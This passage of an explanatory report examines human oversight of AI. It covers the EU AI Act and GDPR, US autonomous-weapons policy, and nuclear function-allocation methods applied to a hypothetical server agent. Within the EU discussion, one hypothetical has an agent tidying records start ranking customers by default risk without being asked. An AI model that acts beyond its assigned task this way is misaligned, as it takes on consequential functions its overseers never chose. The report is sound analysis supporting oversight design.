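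The GDPR also differs less from the AI Act than it first appears. Article 22 permits fully automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision, and whoever handles that request is on the loop. European data protection authorities have also advised that token involvement does not count as human involvement. The practical conclusion still holds despite these objections, because an approval step is useful only if the person responsible sometimes refuses approval.

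The Court of Justice of the EU made it harder to satisfy Article 22 with a formal human role. Its *SCHUFA* ruling (Case C-634/21, December 2023) concerned a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay loans. As Baum and Laux note, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to make a contract. An analyst using ONR's four stages might classify the calculation as information analysis and assign it to a machine, but leave the decision to a loan officer. If the officer nearly always follows the score, EU law may treat the calculation as the decision.

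### Dates, standards and guidelines

The oversight rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. The Omnibus did not amend Article 14 or Article 26. The GDPR already applies, so a bank that scores applicants today has to comply with its Article 22.

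If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the provider can keep selling the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A provider that replaced the model inside an older credit-scoring system would have to work out whether this was a significant change.

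The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some requirements, including those in Article 14, for Annex I products where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

Many providers will probably rely on a harmonised standard, which translates legal requirements into technical specifications. Such standards help providers demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is a draft that the German standards institute published on 7 August 2026, with public comments due by 7 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the final formal vote if this consultation is positive. Comments would then not be addressed until the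 next version.

The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has headings that a nuclear designer would recognise, including the reaction timeframe, overload, the review of oversight assignments, and cases where people cannot technically intervene in real time. The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Prior approval is not one of these categories, although a separate part on remote biometric identification covers technical ways to block unreviewed outputs. This supports the view that prior approval is a special case in the Act.

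The Commission must also write guidelines on applying several parts of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26. The Omnibus sets no deadline for them, but its preamble calls for supporting measures to be in place "in due time".

### What the Spanish supervisor recommends

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide for companies that want to prepare before the harmonised standards are ready. AESIA expects the deployer to choose how much autonomy a system has and to document that choice and the related procedures. The provider supplies the technical means, including a way to switch the system off immediately. The guide lists 32 items of documentation, such as manuals for the oversight screens and a description of the deployer's governance.

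AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many actions. In one example, a system proposes how much aid a family should receive, and an official examines the case and sets the final amount. The system records both figures. AESIA also suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system produces mistakes in a test environment to check whether staff notice them.

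AESIA's preference for approval goes further than Article 14. The difference is partly one of definition, because AESIA uses "on the loop" for a person who reviews actions after they have happened. Its main concern is that harm to fundamental rights may be difficult to reverse. That is a good reason to require approval before a family loses its aid, but a weaker reason to require it for everything a high-risk system does. AESIA accepts that people often cannot intervene in every action when the volume is high. A nuclear designer would start from the opposite preference and require evidence for assigning each validation to a person.

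### A credit-scoring system

Suppose a bank buys a scoring system from a software company and uses it for 2,000 loan applications a day. The table separates what EU law requires from what the two companies still have to decide.

| Function | What EU law fixes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate a score | The provider must enable overseers to interpret it, and it may itself count as an automated decision | How the provider explains the score, and how much weight the bank gives it |
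| Grant a loan | Article 14 requires no prior approval, but Article 22 of the GDPR restricts full automation | Which loans, if any, the system may grant alone |
| Refuse a loan | The same rules as for granting one | Whether an officer must agree before the refusal goes out |
| Review a contested decision | If the bank automates decisions under the contract or consent exception, the applicant can obtain human intervention | Who reviews it, with what information and how much time |
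| Suspend the system | Overseers must be able to stop it, and the bank must suspend it if it may present a risk | Which warning signs trigger suspension, and what happens to waiting applications |

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, deployers of credit-rating systems, such as the bank, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and this assessment must cover the human oversight measures. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law automatically meets Article 26's duty to monitor the system, but it must still appoint competent overseers.

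A function allocation record could explain why the bank's measures are commensurate. For "refuse a mortgage", the bank might record that the applicant could lose a home because of an error, that a day's delay does little harm, and that an officer can examine documents the system did not use. The bank could then require an officer to agree before the refusal goes out. For "grant a €500 overdraft", the possible loss is small and the bank can correct the limit later. The bank might let the system act alone, provided that the GDPR permits this, and have an officer check one case in fifty. These reasons cover the risks, autonomy and context that Article 14 mentions, and a regulator could challenge any of them.

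The record should also include staffing, because a bank could write "officer approves all refusals" without having enough officers to examine them. If the bank refused 600 applications a day and an officer needed ten minutes to examine each one, approval would take 100 hours of work, or about thirteen officers working eight hours each. Three officers would have less than two and a half minutes for each case.

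The provider doesn't know how many applications each officer will handle, and the bank may know little about how the model fails, so neither has all the information for such a record. A nuclear operator must combine this information in one safety case. The AI Act divides it between the provider's technical documentation, which must assess the oversight measures needed, and the bank's fundamental rights assessment. The two companies could agree to share one allocation record, with the provider listing known errors and the bank adding its staffing and procedures.

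Even an excellent record cannot override a fixed rule. If Article 22 forbids a fully automated refusal, evidence that the system makes fewer mistakes than the officers will not make the refusal lawful.

### Agents without a single purpose

Article 14 covers the risks of using a system for its intended purpose or under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider determines the intended purpose, which is fairly easy for a credit-scoring system, but a general-purpose agent is harder to classify. If its provider offers it for routine office work, it may not be high-risk, in which case Article 14 does not apply, whatever the agent's account allows it to do.

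The Act has a partial remedy. A bank that gives such an agent a high-risk purpose, such as scoring loan applicants, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give the bank technical access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. The bank could then be legally responsible for designing oversight into an agent it cannot inspect.

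This remedy also works best when somebody has knowingly chosen the new purpose. Suppose the bank asks an agent to tidy its customer records, and the agent starts ranking customers by how likely they are to default, to help sort them. Nobody at the bank decided to introduce credit scoring, and it is unclear whether ranking customers without being asked would count as foreseeable misuse. Article 14 has no category for tasks beyond the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, whereas ONR's list of functions extends to accidents beyond the design basis.

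The Omnibus mentions agentic AI in a list of codes that show which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine, but it adds no oversight duty for agents. The payment company's server agent might therefore fall outside Article 14, unless it served as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. The company would still have good reason to require an engineer's approval before the agent deleted customer data, but it would have to make that rule itself.

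## What US autonomous weapons policy requires of human judgment

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems that serve only military purposes, so armed forces set their own rules for human involvement in AI decisions. The main such US rule for weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. Its central standard requires that a weapon's commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to activate a weapon that then selects its own targets.

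The Pentagon issued the original directive in 2012. The 2023 revision was the first major update, according to Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 but still did not forbid autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

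The directive covers only weapons, and it excludes cyberspace capabilities. An AI agent that sabotages an enemy's computer network therefore falls outside it, however much damage the agent does.

### Three kinds of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous weapon is roughly a human-in-the-loop system, and an operator-supervised weapon is a human-on-the-loop system.

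A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

The boundary depends on how specific that decision is. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that an operator sends against six tanks on a bridge is semi-autonomous. A drone that spends two hours searching a valley for any tank of the same model is autonomous. Its commander has also made a judgment, but can't know which tanks the drone will find or who will be standing beside them.

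Even a semi-autonomous weapon may attack something its operator did not choose. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which find their targets themselves after launch. The crew must follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the missile's sensor will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. If an operator approves a strike on tanks on a bridge, but a bus has taken their place by the time the sensor switches on, the missile may hit the bus. The classification therefore rests on the assumption that crews will choose the right time and place to fire.

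### What "appropriate" means

The directive does not define "appropriate". The US government explained the word in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a paper it submitted to United Nations talks in 2018. The government called the term flexible because no single level of human judgment suits every situation. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon, and a computer may perform some of those functions better than a person. Function allocation is based on similar reasoning.

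The US paper also distinguished judgment from control. An operator who approves every recommended strike by reflex has control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. This is a good objection to relying on an approval button. But a commander who decides earlier won't necessarily judge better, because the situation can change after the weapon is activated.

The directive partly deals with this problem by requiring a weapon to complete its attacks within a period, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. These limits resemble a permitted range. For example, a commander might allow a drone to attack radar vehicles inside a ten-kilometre square until dawn. But the directive sets no maximum for the area or the period, so another commander could choose a whole province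 for a week.

### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners want a stricter standard, which they call "meaningful human control". This usually means that a person must understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee what it will attack, and must be able to limit or stop it. Definitions vary, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not even agreed on how to define a lethal autonomous weapon.

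In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It also recommended keeping these weapons away from civilians and under the supervision of someone able to intervene in time.

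These proposals wouldn't require a person to approve every shot either. A ship's missile defence could meet both the Red Cross's conditions and the US standard. The two differ most over human targets. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people, so a person would have to select every human target, which amounts to an approval requirement. Under the US directive, senior officials could approve a weapon that selects human targets by itself. The Red Cross also wants binding international rules, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

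The US government can reasonably argue that a fixed rule about human control might rule out a machine that distinguishes targets better than its operator. Critics can reply that almost any level of human involvement could count as appropriate. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also leaves much to judgment, so flexibility alone isn't the problem. But a nuclear company has to justify its judgment to an independent inspector, while the officials who approve US weapons belong to the department that wants to use them.

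### Senior reviews and exemptions

Some autonomous weapons need two senior reviews, one before formal development and another before fielding (making the weapon available for operations). Three officials must approve the weapon at each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

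Before development, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and comes with plans for testing. Before fielding, they need a demonstration that the weapon, its screens and controls, and the operators' training allow that judgment in practice. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages.

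The table shows which weapons need these reviews. "Materiel" is military equipment, and "non-kinetic" force works without physical impact, as when a jammer blocks a drone's radio link.

| Weapon and use | Example | Two senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon without an autonomous mode | A missile that homes in on a ship chosen by an operator | Not required |
| Operator-supervised weapon that protects bases with personnel, or crewed platforms, from time-critical or saturation attacks by materiel | A gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a base | Not required |
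| Operator-supervised weapon that protects deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles from materiel | A gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | Not required |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | A jammer that disables drones | Not required |
| Any other autonomous weapon | A drone that searches a valley for a model of tank | Required |

A previously approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, but this waiver does not cover the testing that the directive separately requires. The senior officials approve a weapon and its intended uses without approving each action it takes, much as the payment company's managers might approve the range of actions an agent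 is permitted to take without approving each one.

### Defence against fast attacks

The exemption for time-critical or saturation attacks gives a function to a machine largely because a person would be too slow. ONR's 30-minute rule for reactor faults rests on similar reasoning. A saturation attack can also overload an operator, who may have time to judge one incoming missile but not forty. The directive does not define "time-critical" or "saturation", so it gives designers no number of seconds or missiles to test against.

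Besides the speed condition, the weapon must fire at equipment, protect a place or vehicle with people in it, and have an operator who can intervene. These conditions make automation easier to defend, since shooting at a harmless rocket usually does little damage, while missing a dangerous one may kill many people. But equipment can have people inside, like the allied aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003.

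The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles does not mention fast attacks. A supervised gun on an uncrewed boat could fire at a slowly approaching vessel without having gone through senior review, even if the operator had ten minutes to decide. The rules of engagement might still require the operator's approval, but the directive would not.

A more serious problem is that fast attacks leave operators very little time to supervise these weapons, even though the Pentagon accepts less senior scrutiny for them partly because they are supervised. If an interceptor reaches its target in eight seconds, the claim that an operator can stop it needs evidence. The directive requires realistic testing but doesn't require designers to compare the time an operator has with the time an operator needs.

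### How the directive compares with function allocation

The directive includes parts of the four steps of nuclear function allocation, with the largest gaps in the middle steps. It lists several functions of an attack, such as tracking targets and choosing when to fire, but it does not require designers to list every function of their own weapon and assign each one to people, machines, or both.

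Under the US policy, the speed of the attack, the type of target, the kind of force and whether there are people to protect all help determine whether senior officials review a weapon. These criteria don't determine how much human judgment a particular function needs. Similarly, the payment company could have a rule about which agents its board must approve, but none about which of an agent's actions an engineer must approve.

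Under the directive, Pentagon guidance must require officials to document their decision that a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. A later reviewer can check that record. The directive does not require a similar record of why designers gave target selection to the machine or which alternatives they rejected. Classified files may contain such reasons, but outsiders can't examine them. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the review process.

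The testing duties come closest to nuclear practice. Testers must try weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. They must retest the weapon after later changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. The military service that owns the weapon must monitor whether changes in its design or operating environment call for more tests. These duties are much more specific than the EU AI Act's wording on oversight.

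But the directive contains no performance targets. It instead makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Designers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive does not define "acceptable". A demonstration might show that an operator can find the stop button without measuring how often operators press it when the weapon has selected the wrong target.

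Some evidence suggests that practice falls short of policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress. The office questioned ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment. The division that helps teach staff the principles had filled only three of its ten positions. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so the survey can't establish how often weapons programmes break Directive 3000.09.

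### Changes in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. Bloomberg News reviewed the unpublished text and described it in a June article republished by NDTV. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon envisions moving from systems in which a person initiates actions (human-in-the-loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (human-on-the-loop). It adds in the doctrine that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

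The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for attacks whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not necessarily conflict with the chapter, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. The directive does not guarantee that the practice will continue, since it already permits autonomous target selection.

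On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretary of defense (whom the administration calls the secretary of war) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year afterwards. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the January 2023 directive is still the latest public text, though an unpublished update may exist.

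The memorandum gives few clues about what an update would contain. It calls for AI that is reliable and controllable and that respects the chain of command, but it does not mention human judgment over the use of force. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a person on the loop could do. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the order could lead to a major policy change.

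An update could also change what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile. Otherwise, an operator might formally select every target while accepting nearly everything on the software's list. The *SCHUFA* ruling dealt with a similar problem, in which a credit score could largely determine a lender's decision.

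### The cases for speed and for human judgment

The military case for speed is strongest when an attack arrives faster than a person can respond, because waiting for approval may mean losing a ship. Supporters also argue that an enemy willing to automate will act first, and that a weapon that needs permission becomes useless when jamming cuts its link to the operator. According to the targeting doctrine, AI can also analyse intelligence at a scale and speed far beyond human capacity.

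Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, saying "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The newspaper also cited estimates that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That figure is a good reason to buy drones quickly, but it includes drones that people fly remotely, so it is weak evidence for letting drones choose their own targets. The command should begin limited operations by 1 October 2027, according to a memo that Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

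Hegseth's September memo on defences against drones also concerns the approval of equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and any rejected request must include a signed explanation. The risk of delay is real, and a nuclear designer would count it too. But if only refusals need a written explanation, an official in doubt may find it easier to approve, whereas function allocation requires reasons for either choice.

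Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on his experience as a US Army Ranger to argue for human judgment. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the position of enemy fighters. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the information, but he opposes letting it make the decision. In his view, a machine can compare a crouching child with patterns in its data but can't judge whether the child is playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

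His mistake also shows that human approval can fail even when a capable person has time to consult others. He does not compare the error rates of soldiers and machines, and a better sensor or model might weaken his argument. Still, his distinction between surroundings is useful. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them, but not in close combat among civilians.

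Anthropic, which supplies AI tools to the Pentagon, has also argued that its technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Bloomberg reported that this position led to a dispute with the Pentagon. The reliability argument could stop applying as models improve, unlike a moral objection to letting machines kill.

A designer could combine these arguments by considering both how much time is available and how hard the target is to identify. Missile defence at sea leaves little time to decide, but the targets are fairly distinctive, so there is a good case for automation. A planned strike on a house may give a person hours to investigate. An ambush in a crowded street is the hardest case because a person may be too slow and a machine may be unable to tell fighters from civilians. In that case, a designer might follow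 Pulliam and colleagues' advice and redesign the function, for example by giving soldiers better protection so they have more time before they must fire.

### Nuclear weapons

US policy treats the use of nuclear weapons differently. In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. The law assigns these actions to people before any designer compares what people and machines can do, and it makes no exception for fast attacks or for machines that outperform people. An allocation based on speed alone could favour a machine, because a president might have only minutes to respond to a reported missile launch.

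The reservation is only a statement of policy, and its wording on human action covers carrying out the decision, not all the analysis that leads to it. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon went further and promised a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president as well. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack, people could still make the decision and carry it out, but they might all be relying on the same false report.

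A White House framework from October 2024 also barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from these nuclear decisions. The June 2026 memorandum probably ended that ban, because it rescinded the memorandum that the framework accompanied, along with its associated guidance. It could not repeal the policy that Congress had put into law.

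## Assigning each function to a person, a machine or both

After listing its functions, a company can assign each one to a person, a machine or both. Nuclear designers settle the compulsory assignments first, then compare how well people and machines would perform the rest. The comparison can justify requiring human approval when there is evidence that a person would improve the decision. It can't show that someone has a right to a human decision, so that reason for requiring approval has to come from outside the process.

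### Fixing the criteria first

ONR's rule that the criteria come first is meant to prevent "retrospective bias". If the payment company's managers write the criteria after watching its server agent release new code in four minutes, they may give speed a high weight and forget to consider the damage a faulty release could do. They should decide on the criteria, the weights and the minimum acceptable performance before anyone sees a demonstration.

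ONR expects companies to revisit their criteria as research on people and technology advances. The payment company could do this fairly by applying any new criterion to every function, but changing a criterion's weight just to keep one assignment would bring the bias back.

ONR tells its inspectors to challenge companies that assign functions using only a short list of what people and machines do best. Some of ONR's wider criteria, such as physical strength, hardly matter for an AI agent. The table lists the relevant ones, adapted for AI agents.

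| Criterion | Question for the payment company |
|---|---|
| Legal requirements | Does a law require or forbid a person's decision? |
| Importance of the function | How badly would a failure harm customers? |
| Maturity of the technology | Has this model done this task on similar servers? |
| Conflicts between functions | Could a security measure block an urgent repair? |
| Supporting work | Is maintaining and testing the agent harder than the work it replaces? |
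| Awareness | If the agent fails halfway, will engineers know what it has already done? |
| Trust | Will engineers believe the agent against other evidence, or hesitate to switch it off? |
| Workload and availability | Will an engineer with enough time be on duty? |
| Quality of the remaining job | Will engineers be bored, or lose interest in the work? |

The company should also consider whether it could reverse a mistake, which ONR doesn't list as a separate factor. ONR's list omits fairness and dignity too, except where a legal or regulatory requirement covers them.

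### The IAEA's four classes

The IAEA's experts sort functions into four classes. Some functions must be automated because they exceed human ability, at least under the worst conditions. For the payment company, one might be filtering hostile traffic that arrives at a million requests a second. Others are better automated. People could do them, but a machine would be more consistent or would spare people tedious work, such as comparing every backup with the original.

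People should get functions that need flexibility or inference from incomplete knowledge, such as responding to a new kind of attack. People and machines should share the remaining functions. For example, the agent could detect suspicious traffic and an engineer could decide what to do about it.

The experts regard only one of their four classes as absolute, the functions that must be automated. They treat the other three as matters of judgment, and they have no class for functions that people must perform. They also advise designers to find out why a rule requires automation, since some of these rules come from custom. It would be useful to do the same for rules that require a person.

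### The 1983 decision method

The four classes don't tell a designer how to choose among them. Pulliam and colleagues give a design team a longer sequence of questions, which this list condenses:

1. Must a machine perform the function? It must if conditions are too dangerous for people, if the task is beyond them, or if law or safety policy requires automation. The team then checks that automation is feasible.
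2. Must a person perform it? A person must if a law or labour agreement requires it, if people would otherwise lose control of the plant's basic purpose, or if automation is infeasible. The team then checks that a person can do it.
3. How well would each perform? The team considers eight kinds of work: sensing, monitoring, processing information, interpreting, deciding, storing and retrieving information, responding, and controlling.
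4. Is a person or a machine clearly better? If so, the team assigns the whole function accordingly.
5. Could they divide the work? A machine might do the sensing while a person decides.
6. Would doing the work help the operators? The team may give them a task because they are already on duty, because it keeps them informed about the plant, or because it makes the job more satisfying.
7. Does anything else favour one choice? Cost, earlier practice and the crew's preferences can settle the remaining cases.

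If a function is too broad for a single answer, the team splits it and starts again.

Pulliam and colleagues want the team to spend only a few minutes on each function at first. They say its chair should come from outside both the engineering design team and the human factors team, and should record the reasons for each decision and any important objections. At the payment company, the chair could come from outside both the team that runs the agent and the engineers who would approve its actions.

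These assignments are only hypotheses, which the team tests by a stricter standard in a second phase. The team checks whether people can meet the demands of each function and of all their functions together, whether the cost is acceptable, and whether training and procedures are adequate. It also checks whether operators will know enough about the state of the plant and find the job satisfying. If an assignment fails, the team may have to change the equipment, the training or the function itself.

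Pulliam and colleagues compare expected human and machine performance on a chart, with one axis for each. They use two axes because a machine isn't necessarily good at what people do badly. For instance, both can slowly sort objects by size, and neither is well suited to weighing many competing values.

Let H be the expected human performance, M the expected machine performance, and a the minimum acceptable level. Let r be the ratio at which one is clearly better than the other. The chart then gives these rules:

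- If both H and M are below a, redesign the function, or include it only as a last resort.
- If only one of them reaches a, choose that one.
- If both reach a and M/H is at least r, prefer the machine. If H/M is at least r, prefer the person.
- If both reach a and neither ratio reaches r, decide on other grounds, such as cost.

Law, cost or workers' preferences can override the result. Pulliam and colleagues put no numbers on the chart, because each estimate combines many things that are hard to measure.

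### Three functions of the server agent

The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10. They assume a minimum of 4 and a ratio of 1.5.

| Function | Engineer | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a web server that has stopped responding | 5 | 9 | The agent restarts it, since 9/5 = 1.8 |
| Decide whether to block an internet address that a partner bank uses | 8 | 5 | An engineer decides, since 8/5 = 1.6 |
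| Judge whether new code is safe to release to every server at once | 3 | 3 | The company redesigns the function |

The agent gets a high score for restarting the server because it can respond within seconds at any hour, while an engineer would have to wake up and log in first. A restart outside the daily settlement also rarely does harm. The engineer scores better on blocking the address because they can phone the partner bank and ask about the strange traffic.

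Neither the agent nor an engineer is good enough at judging the new code. The company's tests can't reproduce all the traffic from real customers, and an engineer who reads thousands of lines will probably miss some faults. The company could instead release the code to one server in fifty, compare its rate of failed payments with the other servers' rates, and automatically restore the old version if failures rise. It would then score these smaller functions separately. The agent might get an 8 for comparing failure rates, though it got only a 3 for predicting them.

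The decision about the partner bank requires human approval if the agent prepares the block and an engineer must agree to it. Neither score in the table measures this arrangement. The engineer's 8 is for investigating the traffic independently. An engineer who starts from the agent's recommendation might do better because the agent has collected useful evidence, or worse because the recommendation discourages further investigation. The company should score the two working together as a third option.

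Small errors in the scores can also change the result. If a new model raised the agent's score from 5 to 6, the ratio would fall to 1.33, and the choice might depend on cost. Two competent teams could easily disagree by one point. The company could record a range for each score and run a test whenever the ranges allow more than one result.

### Two starting points

A nuclear designer would also ask whether the company could avoid depending on the engineer at all, because ONR's principle EHF.2 is to minimise and substantiate dependence on human action. ONR may still accept human actions under written procedures when a function is less demanding or there is more time.

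AI rules often start by adding a person, as the EU AI Act and the Spanish supervisor's guide do for high-risk systems. They differ most from nuclear guidance on functions in which mistakes would be severe or hard to correct. The IAEA's experts advise designers not to give these functions to people, while people who write AI rules often want human approval for them.

Both views can make sense, because they concern different jobs. The IAEA's experts worried that an operator performing a function would make a mistake. An approver checks what a machine proposes, and if nothing else changes, an additional check can only help. But something else usually changes. A company that would never let an agent delete customer records on its own may allow it to do so with an engineer's approval. The safety of the records then depends on the engineer, and under EHF.2 the company would need evidence that the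 engineer catches bad deletions.

AI agents are less predictable than the machines nuclear designers had in mind, which is the case for starting with a person. A reactor's shutdown system does a narrow job that engineers can specify and test. The IAEA's experts thought that automation needed precise specifications but that people could handle loosely defined tasks. An AI agent can also attempt a loosely defined task, but without a specification it is hard to test whether the agent did the task correctly. Replacing the engineer with such an agent would reduce dependence on human action but might make the company less safe.

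EHF.2 doesn't require that exchange, since a company can often depend less on both. If the agent's account can't delete backups, the backups survive a mistake by the agent and a careless approval by the engineer. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review by researchers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, makes a similar point about new reactors. When a tube in a steam generator breaks, an automatic system normally shuts down the reactor, operators isolate the damaged generator, and naturally circulating water helps cool the core. The researchers want designers to consider such natural and passive protection alongside people and AI when allocating functions.

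The payment company should therefore look for a technical limit before adding an approval requirement. It should keep the requirement where any limit that worked would also block useful actions, as with the partner bank's address.

### Giving people what the machine cannot do

ONR's list of biases includes the assumption that an operator can do whatever the technology can't. This assumption can lead to useless approval requirements. Suppose the agent can't tell whether an administrator's login at midnight is genuine, so the company requires an engineer to approve every such login. If the engineer sees only the same name, time and location as the agent, the engineer may do no better than guessing. The company would need to give the engineer another source of information, such as a phone call to the administrator.

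The 1983 method has a safeguard against this bias. When automation is infeasible, the team must assign the function to a person and then check that a person can do it. If not, the team has to divide the function, redefine it or find another engineering solution. This check is easy to skip. The IAEA's experts noted that designers may give a function to people because automation would be expensive or because nobody has specified the function precisely. Designers may also do so to get results sooner, since a person can start work from an instruction that is too vague for an engineer to build a conventional machine from.

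ONR asks inspectors to look closely at human functions that involve large quantities of data, high accuracy, high repeatability or quick recovery. Reviewing an agent's code often involves at least the first two. Requiring an engineer to approve 5,000 changed lines in one morning is probably a poor arrangement for both the company and the engineer.

Other biases on ONR's list could affect approval requirements. A company might copy a rule from another industry, choose the cheapest arrangement, or use whatever its software supplier offers. If the agent comes with an "approve" button, the company may add approvals without asking whether a spending limit would work better. It might also choose human approval because it is difficult to prove that software is safe, although evidence about people can be hard to get too.

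Pulliam and colleagues described the opposite bias, a constant tendency for designers to automate as much as affordable technology allows without asking whether they should. The company therefore needs a reason for every function it gives to the agent, including those that nobody wants to do.

### Objections to comparing people with machines

In 1963, the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected that people and machines are complementary rather than comparable. If designers judge people by measures suited to machines, such as speed and consistency, machines will usually look better. These measures are least useful when something unexpected happens, which is when people's flexibility matters most.

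The 1983 method partly addresses Jordan's objection because it lets people and machines share a function and gives operators some work for reasons other than performance. But its chart still compares people and machines on the same scale. An engineer who phones the partner bank may learn that the strange traffic comes from a planned test. This is a different kind of work from the agent's, which a score of 8 doesn't show. Someone who later reviewed the decision would find the written reason more useful than the score.

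Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that comparison lists wrongly treat human and machine strengths as fixed. Automating a task changes the work that remains and can create new human weaknesses. The payment company's engineer might deserve a score of 8 today, after investigating twenty suspicious addresses a week, but only a 5 after a year of approving the agent's recommendations. Dekker and Woods thought designers should focus on making people and automation work well together.

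ONR's criteria partly answer this objection because they include lost awareness, misplaced trust and boredom, and monitoring in real use may reveal other problems. But the team still has to predict these effects when it assigns each function, and Dekker and Woods argue that they are hard to predict. The company should therefore reassess its engineers periodically, as well as assessing each new model.

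Robert Fuld, a human factors engineer who drew on the history of nuclear control rooms, argued in 2000 that function allocation was a useful theory but not a practical method. Pulliam and colleagues had already reported evidence for this view. Their firm examined military projects in 1979 and 1980, when defence regulations required function allocation, and found no case in the literature in which designers had allocated control functions in an orderly way across a whole system.

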